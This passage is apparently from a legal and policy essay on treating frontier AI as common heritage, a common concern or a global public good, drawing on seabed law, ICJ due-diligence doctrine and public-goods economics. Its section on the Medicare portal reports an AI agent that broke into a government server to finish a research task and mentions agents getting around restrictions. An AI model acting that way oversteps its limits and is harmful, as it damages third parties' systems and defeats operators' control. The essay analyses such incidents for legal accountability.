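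Full common heritage status makes little sense for compute. Chips are manufactured goods, and vesting rights to them in humankind would mean taking them from the companies that bought them. A duty to reserve part of the capacity would apply only one element of the regime and leave ownership of the rest unchanged.

Part XI offers a better model for safety knowledge. Under Article 14 of Annex III, a miner may claim that data it gives the Authority are proprietary, unless the Authority needs them to write rules on safety and the protection of the marine environment. Equipment designs remain protected even then. A similar rule for AI would let a laboratory keep its training methods secret but require it to report how its models failed in tests. Separating the two would be harder than in mining, because a full account of a failure can reveal much about the method. But a laboratory could not claim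 that a secret method of detecting sabotage was proprietary, at least where regulators needed it to set a standard.

### The global tree of knowledge

The best reason to think that AI in some sense belongs to everyone comes from moral philosophy. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies. One of their five arguments starts from what they call the global tree of knowledge, the stock of ideas, data and methods that people have built up over millennia and still add to. Modern AI depends on the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole, on publicly funded research and on much else that no company could have produced alone.

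Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make two arguments. The first is that science is a cooperative practice that spans generations, and those who draw on its common stock of knowledge should give something back. Normally they should at least publish their results, but where publication would be dangerous, a developer can contribute through tools and services that improve people's lives. The second is that today's miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers all sustain the system that makes a frontier model possible, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that wages and taxes repay them all fairly.

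The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a benefit from others do not owe them payment for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh seem right to answer that AI developers are not passive, since they process public knowledge on an industrial scale to make commercial products. A harder objection for them is that developers never agreed to join a global scientific practice with duties attached. They reply that the lack of consent casts doubt on coercion but much less on what fairness requires. But a treaty regime would coerce developers through fines and perhaps seizures, so its defenders need a further argument. The obvious one is that governments already tax people who never individually consented.

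It is also unclear whether the argument applies to everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask what a young child or a fisher on a remote island has contributed to AI. They accept that the claim may not be strictly universal unless humankind also owns the Earth's natural resources in common. They answer that nobody can trace who contributed what, so in practice the best way to fulfil the duty is to share widely. That justifies erring on the side of inclusion, but it does not show that each person has earned a share.

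Training data seem to make the claim more concrete, because developers train models on text and images that a very large number of people made, mostly without payment. But a scheme that rewarded contributions of data would give the least to people who have put little or nothing online. These include the estimated two billion people without internet access, a figure Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, many of whom are among the poorest. Many of the texts also have owners, and a novelist who claims a fee for her book is asserting private property, which is nearly the opposite of common heritage. The tree of knowledge argument is a better case for universal sharing because it counts contributions other than data.

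Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the sharing of benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expressly separate the claim to benefit from a right to govern the technology. They mention measures such as open publication, free access and public provision of services, all of which a government could pursue while developers kept title to their models. Part XI and the Moon Agreement give the status of common heritage of mankind to places and their natural resources, although René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, regarded science as part of that heritage.

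### Natural resources and public trusts

That limit is the main objection to using the category for AI. The seabed and the Moon lie outside every state, nobody made them, and nobody owned them when governments negotiated the rules. Companies made the weights and the chips, own or control them, and keep them on the territory of states with full power to regulate them. Article 137 didn't require any mining company to give up a mine it already owned, but a developer would lose its main asset if the same rule applied to AI.

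Part XI even contains a precedent against the proposal. It makes the nodules common heritage but leaves the machines that lift them with their builders, and a frontier model resembles the machines more than the nodules. Under Article 144, the Authority has to acquire technology, and states should help transfer it on fair and reasonable terms.

An advocate could reply that the Convention distinguishes between minerals still in the seabed and minerals already recovered. Public knowledge and data would be the common heritage, and weights would be the recovered ore, which a developer may own if it meets the terms of its contract and pays a royalty. This version confiscates nothing and fits the tree-of-knowledge argument well. But a mining contract gives one company an exclusive area because two companies cannot lift the same nodule, whereas any number of developers can train on the same encyclopedia.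 Since there would be nothing scarce to allocate, the contract would serve mainly to collect the royalty and attach conditions, which a tax and a safety law could do as well.

Attempts to extend common heritage status have mostly failed. Mirasola reports that scholars and some governments have proposed it for the atmosphere, rainforests and biodiversity, and that at least the developed states opposed nearly all of these proposals. The United States has resisted it even for the genes of deep-sea organisms. Governments first accepted crop genes as a common heritage but later reasserted their sovereignty over them.

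Mirasola's own reading of the doctrine weakens the objection somewhat. He writes about natural resources beyond national jurisdiction, so applying his reading to AI extends it. He compares common heritage to the public trust, a doctrine of American property law under which a state government holds certain resources for the use of its people. In 1892 the US Supreme Court relied on the public trust to rule that Illinois could not transfer part of Chicago's waterfront to a railway company. Courts have since extended the doctrine from shipping and fishing to recreation and ecology, and the Supreme Court of India has adopted it.

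On this reading, a regime's designers must decide what property the trust covers, who the beneficiaries are and how they can enforce their rights, and who the trustee is and how it must protect the property. Mirasola argues that the type of resource matters less than the reason for opening it to everyone. One such reason is that general use would produce more economic value than exclusive ownership, as with roads and navigable rivers. This reason could apply to older models, which have lost most of their positional value but could still help thousands of hospitals and schools. It is weaker for the newest models and for any model whose release would be dangerous.

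A public trust can also allow private use. In a 1983 case about Mono Lake, the California Supreme Court held that the state has a duty of "continuing supervision" over water that others have already appropriated. A government with a similar duty towards AI could reopen a developer's licence years after granting it.

The analogy fails on the question of title. California could supervise the water because the state had held it in trust for the public before anyone diverted it, but no government has held a private company's weights in that way. The public-trust reading works better for some of the ingredients of AI. Governments do hold health records, archives, publicly owned supercomputers and the results of some research they fund. They could treat these as trust property and set conditions for developers who want to use them, such as cheap access for public hospitals.

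Enforcement is also a weakness, as Mirasola acknowledges for the seabed. American citizens can sometimes sue a state government that neglects its trust, but the international chamber for seabed disputes is open only to countries, bodies created by the Convention, and companies with mining contracts. Under an AI trust on the same model, a villager in Malawi would be a beneficiary but would have no court to go to.

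### The seabed record

The common heritage principle may bind even states that never joined the Convention, but only with respect to the seabed. Völkerrechtsblog adopts what it calls the majority view, that the principle has become customary law there. On this view, the United States, which is not among the Convention's 170 parties, still may not simply mine the Area and keep the profits. It would also struggle to claim to be a persistent objector to the whole principle, because the Nixon administration supported common heritage status for the Area and later US objections were largely to the institutions and payments in Part XI. States have no comparable practice of treating AI models or chips as common heritage, so applying the principle to them would require a new treaty.

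The Authority has also been slow. It started work on rules for commercial mining in 2014, five years before OpenAI's GPT-2. Its Council postponed them again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Assembly of all 172 members then ended without an agreement, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports. Over 45 states now want a moratorium because of the risk to deep-sea life. Delay may well be the right policy for the seabed, but an AI authority that took as long would be writing rules for models that were no longer in use.

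The rules on sharing benefits are unfinished too. *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing* (Gu, 2026) treats them as a precondition for mining. The Authority's Finance Committee has worked on them since 2018 and still has to settle what counts as a benefit, which costs to deduct and how to rank the recipients. It is considering a Common Heritage Fund, which would spend money on research and sustainability instead of paying it all out to states. That would reduce the risk that a government spends its share on a war, but Gu warns that it could leave less money for the developing states the Convention names. An AI fund would face the same choice between paying governments and running its own programmes.

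Meanwhile, the United States has returned to licensing seabed mining on its own. On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits under a US statute for mining beyond national jurisdiction. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its US subsidiary five days later. Nearly 40 states backed a statement by the Authority's secretary-general that all mining in the Area needs the Authority's supervision.

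The company has since enlarged its application from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued NOAA in September 2026 for certifying one of the company's exploration applications. In November, Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* reported that the company expected a decision on certifying the enlarged application by mid-December. After certification, the permit would still need an environmental review and a final decision.

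The United States holds that the Convention does not bind it and that the freedom of the high seas includes mining. *Concurrent Regimes for the Concept of "Common Heritage" in Seabed Mining*, an article from the US Naval War College's collection, sees this as a dispute over what common heritage means and who may administer it, since the American approach also allows for environmental safeguards and some benefit-sharing. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the statute and the executive order both mention sharing benefits, and suggests that the United States could meet its customary duty through an international fund, though it considers this unlikely and expects enforcement to remain difficult. The remaining sanction is commercial, because parties to the Convention must not recognise rights to minerals that a company recovers outside the Authority's system. The Metals Company could therefore have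 trouble selling its metal in much of the world.

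## Frontier AI as a common concern and a source of cross-border harm

In 1988 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to give the climate common heritage status, which it had proposed for the seabed two decades earlier. The Assembly instead recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind". This meant that Saudi Arabia kept control of its oil and Brazil of its forests, but other states now had a legitimate interest in how those resources were used.

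Two 1992 treaties use the term "common concern" in their preambles. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change applies it to change in the Earth's climate and its harmful effects. The Convention on Biological Diversity applies it to the conservation of biological diversity, while reaffirming that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. A preamble explains a treaty's aims but imposes no duties. Those come from the articles that follow. Every party to the climate convention must develop national programmes, report on them and cooperate with the others. Developed countries must do more, and the richest must help poorer ones pay. Under this principle, which lawyers call "common but differentiated responsibilities", a state's share of the work depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much it can do about it.

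For AI, the common concern would be the danger that frontier models pose to people in every country. OpenAI would still own its weights and Microsoft its data centres, but the governments hosting such companies would have to control the danger and work with other governments to do so. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a handful host frontier developers, so those few would have to do nearly all the work. No treaty yet declares AI a common concern, so a country that wants to hold a host government to account has to rely mainly on customary international law.

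### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The customary rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Albania had known about the mines but had not warned the ships.

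The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the court's fullest account of what prevention requires, given in response to questions from the General Assembly about climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May calls them highly persuasive and expects this one to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges supported it.

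A state does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. It breaches the duty if it fails to act with due diligence, meaning that it did not take the measures reasonably available to it. The court lists what this involves:

- passing laws that cover private as well as public operators, and enforcing them;
- seeking out the scientific information needed to judge the risk;
- taking account of international standards, including non-binding ones;
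- acting on plausible signs of danger without waiting for certainty;
- assessing the risks of major activities before they begin;
- notifying and consulting other states where necessary.

The care required of a state increases with the probability and severity of the harm and with the state's means. For the climate, the court calls the standard "stringent". If the same rules apply to AI, the United States would have to do more than a country with one small laboratory and no specialist regulator. A court could also use soft law such as the Bletchley Declaration, or the tests that most developers already run, as evidence of what a careful government would require.

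According to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies, which governments often blame for the harm. Nobody therefore has to prove that a company acted on the state's behalf. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Savaresi and McVey, 2025) predicts potentially far-reaching consequences for the regulation of private emitters. By the same reasoning, the United States could be responsible for leaving OpenAI unregulated, though not for everything OpenAI does. The voluntary White House accord would be weak evidence of diligence, because the court expects legislation and an enforcement mechanism.

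Whether the duty covers harm done through computer networks is less certain. The climate opinion concerns harm to the environment. The *Corfu Channel* rule is broader, but governments disagree about how it applies online. The Netherlands treats due diligence as a binding obligation in cyberspace. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific customary rule, and the United States has also been reluctant to accept one. A host state could therefore credibly argue that it owes no such duty for a cyberattack by an AI agent. That argument would be weaker if someone used a model to make a pathogen that spread abroad, because the harm would be closer to the cross-border fumes in the *Trail Smelter* case.

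### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that browses and uses software on its own) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent got the Medicare server to run instructions sent through the public query page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

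OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it. The email went to an address for public tips, and staff noticed it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and that Australia expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

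To bring a claim against the United States, Australia would have had to show that the US government failed to regulate OpenAI with due diligence, that the duty of due diligence extends to cyberspace, and that the danger was foreseeable. Foreseeability was harder to show in June 2026 than it would be now, because OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until July. The court says that new knowledge can make the standard of care more demanding. A host government would now struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into someone else's system to finish a task.

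If the agent was running in a data centre in a third country, that country would have had its own duty. But it would probably have known nothing about the run, and a state that only hosts the data centre can do much less about an agent's behaviour than the state that regulates the developer.

International law gave Australia little basis to expect notice. The duty to notify and consult that the court describes falls on governments and applies to planned activities that create a risk of significant harm. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, a state should also warn others of a danger it knows about. The US government would therefore have been expected to warn Australia only if it knew of the break-in itself.

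National reporting laws had the same gap. Australia's, like most, required the organisation that holds the data or runs the system to report a breach, but that organisation, Services Australia, did not know about the break-in. Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and it gives foreign governments no right to the reports.

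The harm was also probably too slight for a claim. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, treats harm as "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Australia's best answer would be that the duty concerns risk as well as damage. An agent that can use a public form to run commands on one government server might do the same on a server that holds patient records.

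Australia had good grounds for a diplomatic complaint but poor grounds for a lawsuit. To get compensation, it would have to show what the court calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a US breach and its loss. This link is easier to show than in climate cases, where many countries' emissions mix in the same atmosphere, and OpenAI has admitted that its agent entered the portal. But Australia would still have to show that proper regulation would have stopped the agent. Its loss would also mostly be the cost of investigating and repairing an old system, and the system's weakness could reduce the award further.

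Australia's own law may be more useful than customary law. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that the government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department and considered referring the intrusion to the police. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require any developer that does business in Australia to report intrusions by its agents within days. OpenAI would have to comply or risk losing the Australian market, whatever position the United States takes on customary law.

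### Does existing law already require states to regulate AI?

The Medicare portal is an example of slight harm that certainly happened. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must already act against a much larger harm that may never happen, human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, with a probability that is unknown but above zero.
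2. The precautionary principle holds that where harm may be serious and irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. It is a general principle of international law and covers any existential risk to humanity.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI now.

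The second step is the most legally doubtful. Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of law rather than custom, so they do not have to prove consistent state practice, but they do have to show that states recognise the principle outside environmental law. The most widely cited version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, refers to "environmental degradation" and requires only "cost-effective measures". In its opinion, the court treats precaution as a guide to interpreting other duties and as part of due diligence, but does not say that it creates a duty by itself.

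This weaker version is enough for the argument. If a state already has a duty to prevent harm, due diligence requires it to act on what the court, quoting the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, calls "plausible indications of potential risks". Precaution then lowers how much evidence is needed, but it cannot create the duty. Druzin and colleagues would have to base that duty on the no-harm rule, which raises the doubts about cyberspace already described, or on the right to life.

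Expert warnings provide limited evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. However, the survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, and the 10% figure seems to come from a different survey of different people. Both surveys measure opinion, whereas the court relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assess thousands of studies and whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on extinction.

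A probability "above zero" is also too low a threshold. If a court simply multiplied probability by deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would count as

$$10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}000$$

expected deaths, and almost any frightening story about a new technology would oblige states to regulate it. The requirement of plausible indications keeps out dangers that nobody can support with evidence. AI probably meets it. Leading researchers have explained how they think a loss of control could happen, and developers have reported agents that got around their restrictions.

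The measures the law requires may depend on how much evidence there is. Due diligence obliges states to seek the information they need to assess a risk. Expert warnings are probably enough to require a government to test frontier models, collect incident reports and pay for independent research. They are much less likely to persuade a court that a government must halt development, which would also delay any medical and economic benefits. Some governments have begun to address the risks. Druzin and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for not directly confronting extinction, but the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers that sign it to assess the risk of losing control of their models.

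Relying on the right to life avoids the question of whether the no-harm rule covers AI, but it has limits. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The court accepts that jurisdiction can sometimes extend abroad but did not decide when it does in climate cases, and the United States has long denied that the covenant applies outside its territory. This hardly matters for extinction, because the United States owes the duty to its own residents, who would also die, but it matters a great deal for a disaster that kills only people in Kenya. Another limit is that China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

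Finally, a claimant needs a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Neither country lets individuals complain to the committee that monitors the covenant. The European Court of Human Rights could hear a case against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, or France, where Mistral is based. In 2024 it found that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change.

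The most realistic route is another advisory opinion. The General Assembly can request one without the host states' consent, as it did on climate change in March 2023. The court took almost 28 months to answer. An opinion on AI would not be binding, and the judges could confine the no-harm rule to the environment. But a favourable opinion would give national courts and foreign ministries an authoritative text to cite, which they now lack.

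### A framework convention with later protocols

A treaty could settle these questions more directly. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and institutions and later add detailed rules in protocols. This model has worked well for the ozone layer. States made a general agreement to protect it in 1985, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set schedules for phasing out the chemicals that destroy it. The climate convention has been less successful. Its Kyoto Protocol set numerical limits for developed countries, but the Paris Agreement replaced that approach with contributions that each country sets for itself. In 2023 the parties concluded that they were collectively not on track to meet the agreement's goals.

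The main advantage of a framework convention for AI is that governments could start before they agree on everything. They might accept in one year that frontier AI is a common concern and that each state must regulate its developers, then argue for several more years about which training runs need a licence. Separate treaties on separate problems would each need their own negotiations and institutions. A framework convention can also let its parties update technical details at their regular meetings. The Paris Agreement, for example, lets its parties make binding rules this way on the information they must supply with their climate plans.

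Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective, because governments can sign the general part, take credit for it and never agree on a protocol. They therefore recommend a hybrid with a wide scope that also includes, from the start, specific duties and enforcement on matters where states already agree. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in 2024, lacks these features. It is binding, but its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

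Incident notification would be a good candidate for an early specific duty. Developers would have to report an intrusion to their government within 72 hours of discovering it, and the government would have to pass the report at once to a named office in the affected country. If OpenAI first identified the Medicare break-in around 12 August, Australia would have known by mid-August instead of 10 September, and the report would not have sat unread in an inbox for public tips. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. To shorten that delay, the convention would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

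A host state could refuse to join. The court's opinion partly addresses this problem for climate change by holding that a state outside the treaties has the same customary duties as other states and must show that its policies meet them. This applies to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. AI has no comparable body of treaties and practice from which a court could work out a non-party's duties. A framework convention that most states joined and followed could slowly create one, although a persistent objector could still escape any new customary rule.

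### What common concern requires for each asset

| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, as before | The developer and those it admits, within safety rules | The host state must require testing, security and monitoring, and warn states at risk | Nobody new; other states get protection from harm |
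| Training compute | The owner, as before | The owner and its tenants, within safety rules | The host state must know of the largest training runs and have their risks assessed in advance | Nobody, unless a treaty adds financial or technical aid |
| Safety knowledge | The holder, as before | The holder, and others to the extent that prevention requires | The host state must collect information on risks and cooperate in sharing it | Other states, which receive warnings and methods of protection |

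Safety knowledge is the only asset this category would spread. The court says states need to pursue initiatives to share knowledge about climate change, partly because climate change is a common concern and partly because each country's ability to prevent harm depends on what the others know. By the same reasoning, a government that learned of a cheap way to stop AI agents from breaking into servers would have to consider telling other governments. States may choose how they cooperate, so the duty would not automatically require companies to open their files.

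The category offers little else to countries without frontier developers, because it distributes the work of preventing harm but not the profits. Developed parties to the Paris Agreement must provide money to developing ones, but that duty comes from a specific article, which sets no amount, and the money is for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. A similar duty for AI might fund a regulator in Malawi or security for its hospitals' computers, but it would not give those hospitals a model for reading scans. The biodiversity convention provides for benefit-sharing, but bases it on each country's sovereignty over the genetic resources that foreign companies want to use, and most countries have no comparable control over frontier AI.

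A poorer country could still ask for access to frontier models on grounds of prevention. If attackers can use these models to find flaws in its software, it may need a model of similar strength to find the flaws first. The duty to cooperate gives it a reasonable argument for using such a model defensively under supervision. It would need another basis, such as the human right to share in the benefits of science, to ask for cheaper access for schools or farming.

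## Frontier AI and safety knowledge as global public goods

The duty to prevent harm gives governments a reason to share safety knowledge, but it does not determine who should pay to produce it. In standard economics, people underpay for public goods because everyone can use them, and diplomats have borrowed the term. A global public good, such as a stable climate or the eradication of smallpox, benefits all countries and is not used up. Some governments and scholars call AI itself a global public good because it could improve health and incomes everywhere. Others apply the term to AI safety, because everyone benefits if no AI model causes a disaster.

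### From economics to diplomacy

The economist Paul Samuelson gave public goods their modern definition in 1954, and Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why groups often fail to supply them. A 1999 book from the United Nations Development Programme, edited by Inge Kaul and two colleagues, brought the idea into diplomacy.

Suppose a safety test costs $c$ to develop and is worth $b$ to each of $n$ countries. Together they gain from developing it if

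$$nb > c,$$

but a country acting alone will pay only if $b > c$. If the test costs \$100 million and is worth \$5 million to each of 100 countries, it would bring \$500 million in benefits, yet no single country would pay for it. Each would rather wait for the others.

Olson noted an exception, the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. If the test were worth \$300 million to the United States, the US government would have reason to develop it whatever other countries did. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions in several countries, suggests that great powers might supply some AI safety this way. The standards would then suit the country that paid for them. The paper also warns that great powers acting separately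 could still drive each other into a race.

Calling something a global public good has no legal effect by itself, unlike giving it common heritage status in a treaty. A declaration that AI safety is a global public good would not create title, duties or a right to a share. In May 2020, President Xi Jinping promised that Chinese COVID-19 vaccines would become a global public good. The next day, the World Health Assembly recognised extensive immunisation against the disease as one. Neither statement entitled any country to vaccine doses, and China later donated some doses and sold many others.

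A treaty can provide for funding, which the term "global public good" does not do by itself. Everyone benefits from the ozone layer, but it is Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol that lets developing countries ask for help with the cost of protecting it. The article set up a fund, with contributions from richer parties, that pays developing countries' agreed extra costs.

### The sum, the best effort and the weakest link

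What a treaty should require depends on how separate efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases. If $g_i$ is the effort of country $i$, the amount of the good that everyone enjoys is

$$G_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i g_i, \qquad G_{\text{best}} = \max_i g_i, \qquad G_{\text{weakest}} = \min_i g_i.$$

In a hypothetical case, countries A, B and C make efforts of 10, 6 and 2 units respectively, and there is money for two more units.

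| | Sum of efforts | Best single effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| A adds two units | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| C adds two units | 20 | 10 | 4 |

When a public good depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, extra work helps no matter who does it. When it depends on the best effort, only extra work by A helps, and when it depends on the weakest, only extra work by C does.

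Incident reporting is roughly a sum, because each report of an AI agent breaking into a server adds to what everyone knows about such agents, whichever country it comes from. (Blomquist and colleagues' example of a sum is the joint development of safety assessment standards.) Each party is tempted to read other people's reports and file none, so the law has to require every party to contribute. It also has to cover most of the countries where developers might work, or some developers will move to countries with the lightest rules.

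Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is a best-effort good. If a laboratory found a way to do this for frontier models, the second-best attempt would add nothing. Requiring every country to run a research programme would therefore waste money. A treaty would need to have most parties help fund a few strong teams, since nobody knows which will succeed, and require the successful team to publish or license its method.

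The security of model weights is a weakest-link good wherever several copies exist. If a developer keeps copies in data centres in five countries, a thief will attack the one with the poorest security, however well the other four are protected. The appropriate duty is a minimum standard for every state that hosts a copy, with money and training for those that cannot meet it. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea to basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI. Far fewer jurisdictions host frontier weights, which makes a treaty on protecting them from theft more feasible but also means that one refusal could defeat it.

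Safety work can become a different type of public good as it moves from discovery to use. One laboratory can invent a method for catching sabotage by models, but the protection it provides depends on the least careful developer of a dangerous model. A research fund alone would pay for the discovery but leave that developer free to ignore the method.

### Safety research that also raises capability

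People who agree that AI safety is a public good disagree about which part of it is the good. Blomquist and colleagues compare several international statements. One, from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Venice, treats technical safety measures and ways to verify them as the good. The Manhattan Declaration of the same year treats scientific understanding of AI as the good, and a Chinese working report treats the ability to govern AI as the good. Blomquist and colleagues separate safety from the resources that produce it. Everyone benefits from a low risk of disaster, but researchers, funding and chips are rivalrous, and their holders can stop others from using them.

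The hardest problem the paper raises is what it calls the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work, and some safety research produces new capabilities. One example is training on human ratings, a method that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop in 2017. People compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The aim was to get systems to do what people want when nobody can define the goal precisely. The method later helped turn a text-completion program into ChatGPT. Sharing it made models easier to control and much better as products.

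Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work by how closely it is tied to capability:

| Easier to separate from capability | Closely tied to capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Research on aligning advanced models with human intentions |
| Test protocols and incident procedures | Tests that themselves rely on sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour | Work that makes a model more reliable |
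| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check |

The sorting is less firm than it looks. The paper cites interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of safety work that might also enable riskier applications. Yet its recommendations list interpretability tools among those that developers can credibly separate from capability. Each statement may be true of different tools. A tool that helps an auditor detect whether a model is lying is of fairly little use to a competitor, but one that helps engineers find the part of a model that causes its mistakes also helps them build a better model. A treaty therefore could not simply declare interpretability shareable, because someone would have to judge each result.

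Developers would also have reasons to label their results misleadingly. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", or describing a capability advance in the language of safety. A fund that paid for safety research would encourage this. A duty to publish safety research would encourage the opposite mislabeling, because a laboratory could keep a valuable method secret by calling it capability research. People who have no stake in the result and can see the unpublished work would have to classify it. The paper suggests trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure, under which a developer shares the main principles of a method and withholds sensitive details.

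When a government shares a method that makes a rival's models safer, it protects everyone but may also help the rival catch up. It has a selfish reason to share only if it values the protection more than its lead. Blomquist and colleagues expect major AI powers to resist sharing advances they think have strategic value. This makes shutdown mechanisms and incident procedures the obvious things to share first, although the most important discoveries will probably come from other areas.

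### Who is responsible for a shared good?

Calling safety a global public good can also make it less clear who has to provide it. A few developers and their host states create most of the danger and have most of the means to reduce it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that these few may face less pressure to act if safety is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI could then answer a complaint about its agents by pointing to the need for better international cooperation. Companies might also spend less on safety research if they had to pay for it and give the results to competitors.

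A declaration carries the first danger, but a treaty can avoid it because it has to specify who does what. For example, a treaty could divide the cost of a safety fund in proportion to ownership of AI computing power. The five American companies that own most of that computing power, or their government, would then pay most of the cost. The United States would probably object to this formula, but it makes clear who pays. Blomquist and colleagues prefer to build up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear, aviation and food safety, partly because responsibility is easier to assign at those levels.

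Their third concern is fairness to developing countries. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint, that poorer countries should not have to slow their growth to solve a problem richer ones had caused. A ministry of health that wants a diagnostic model this year may see an expensive safety requirement as an obstacle. Some critics also object to public-goods theory because it starts from what markets fail to supply and tends to give less attention to unequal access. A model can meet the goal of safety even if some countries cannot afford it. Advocates of a right to AI therefore need an argument about entitlement, which economics doesn't provide.

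### What China means by an "international public good"

China has used the term in diplomacy more than any other country. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 proposed developing AI as a global public good, and a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 issued an action plan that repeats the idea. Xinhua published two English translations of the plan that differ on this point. In *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI is "an international public good that benefits mankind", while in *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it "can also be" one, which describes a possibility rather than a current fact. The legal effect is the same, since an action plan is soft law and neither wording obliges a Chinese company to share anything.

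At a UN meeting in July 2026, China also presented its low-cost open-weight models as a public good that could reduce inequality in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States argued at the meeting that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

China's description of these models as public goods is correct in economic terms, but private companies pay for them, and private companies tend to undersupply public goods. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that open weights win users for Chinese developers but take away their pricing power. Nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run. If investors lose patience, or if the Chinese government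 decides that a future model is too valuable to publish, countries that rely on these models will still have the old weights but no claim to the new ones.

### Does the World AI Cooperation Organization require sharing?

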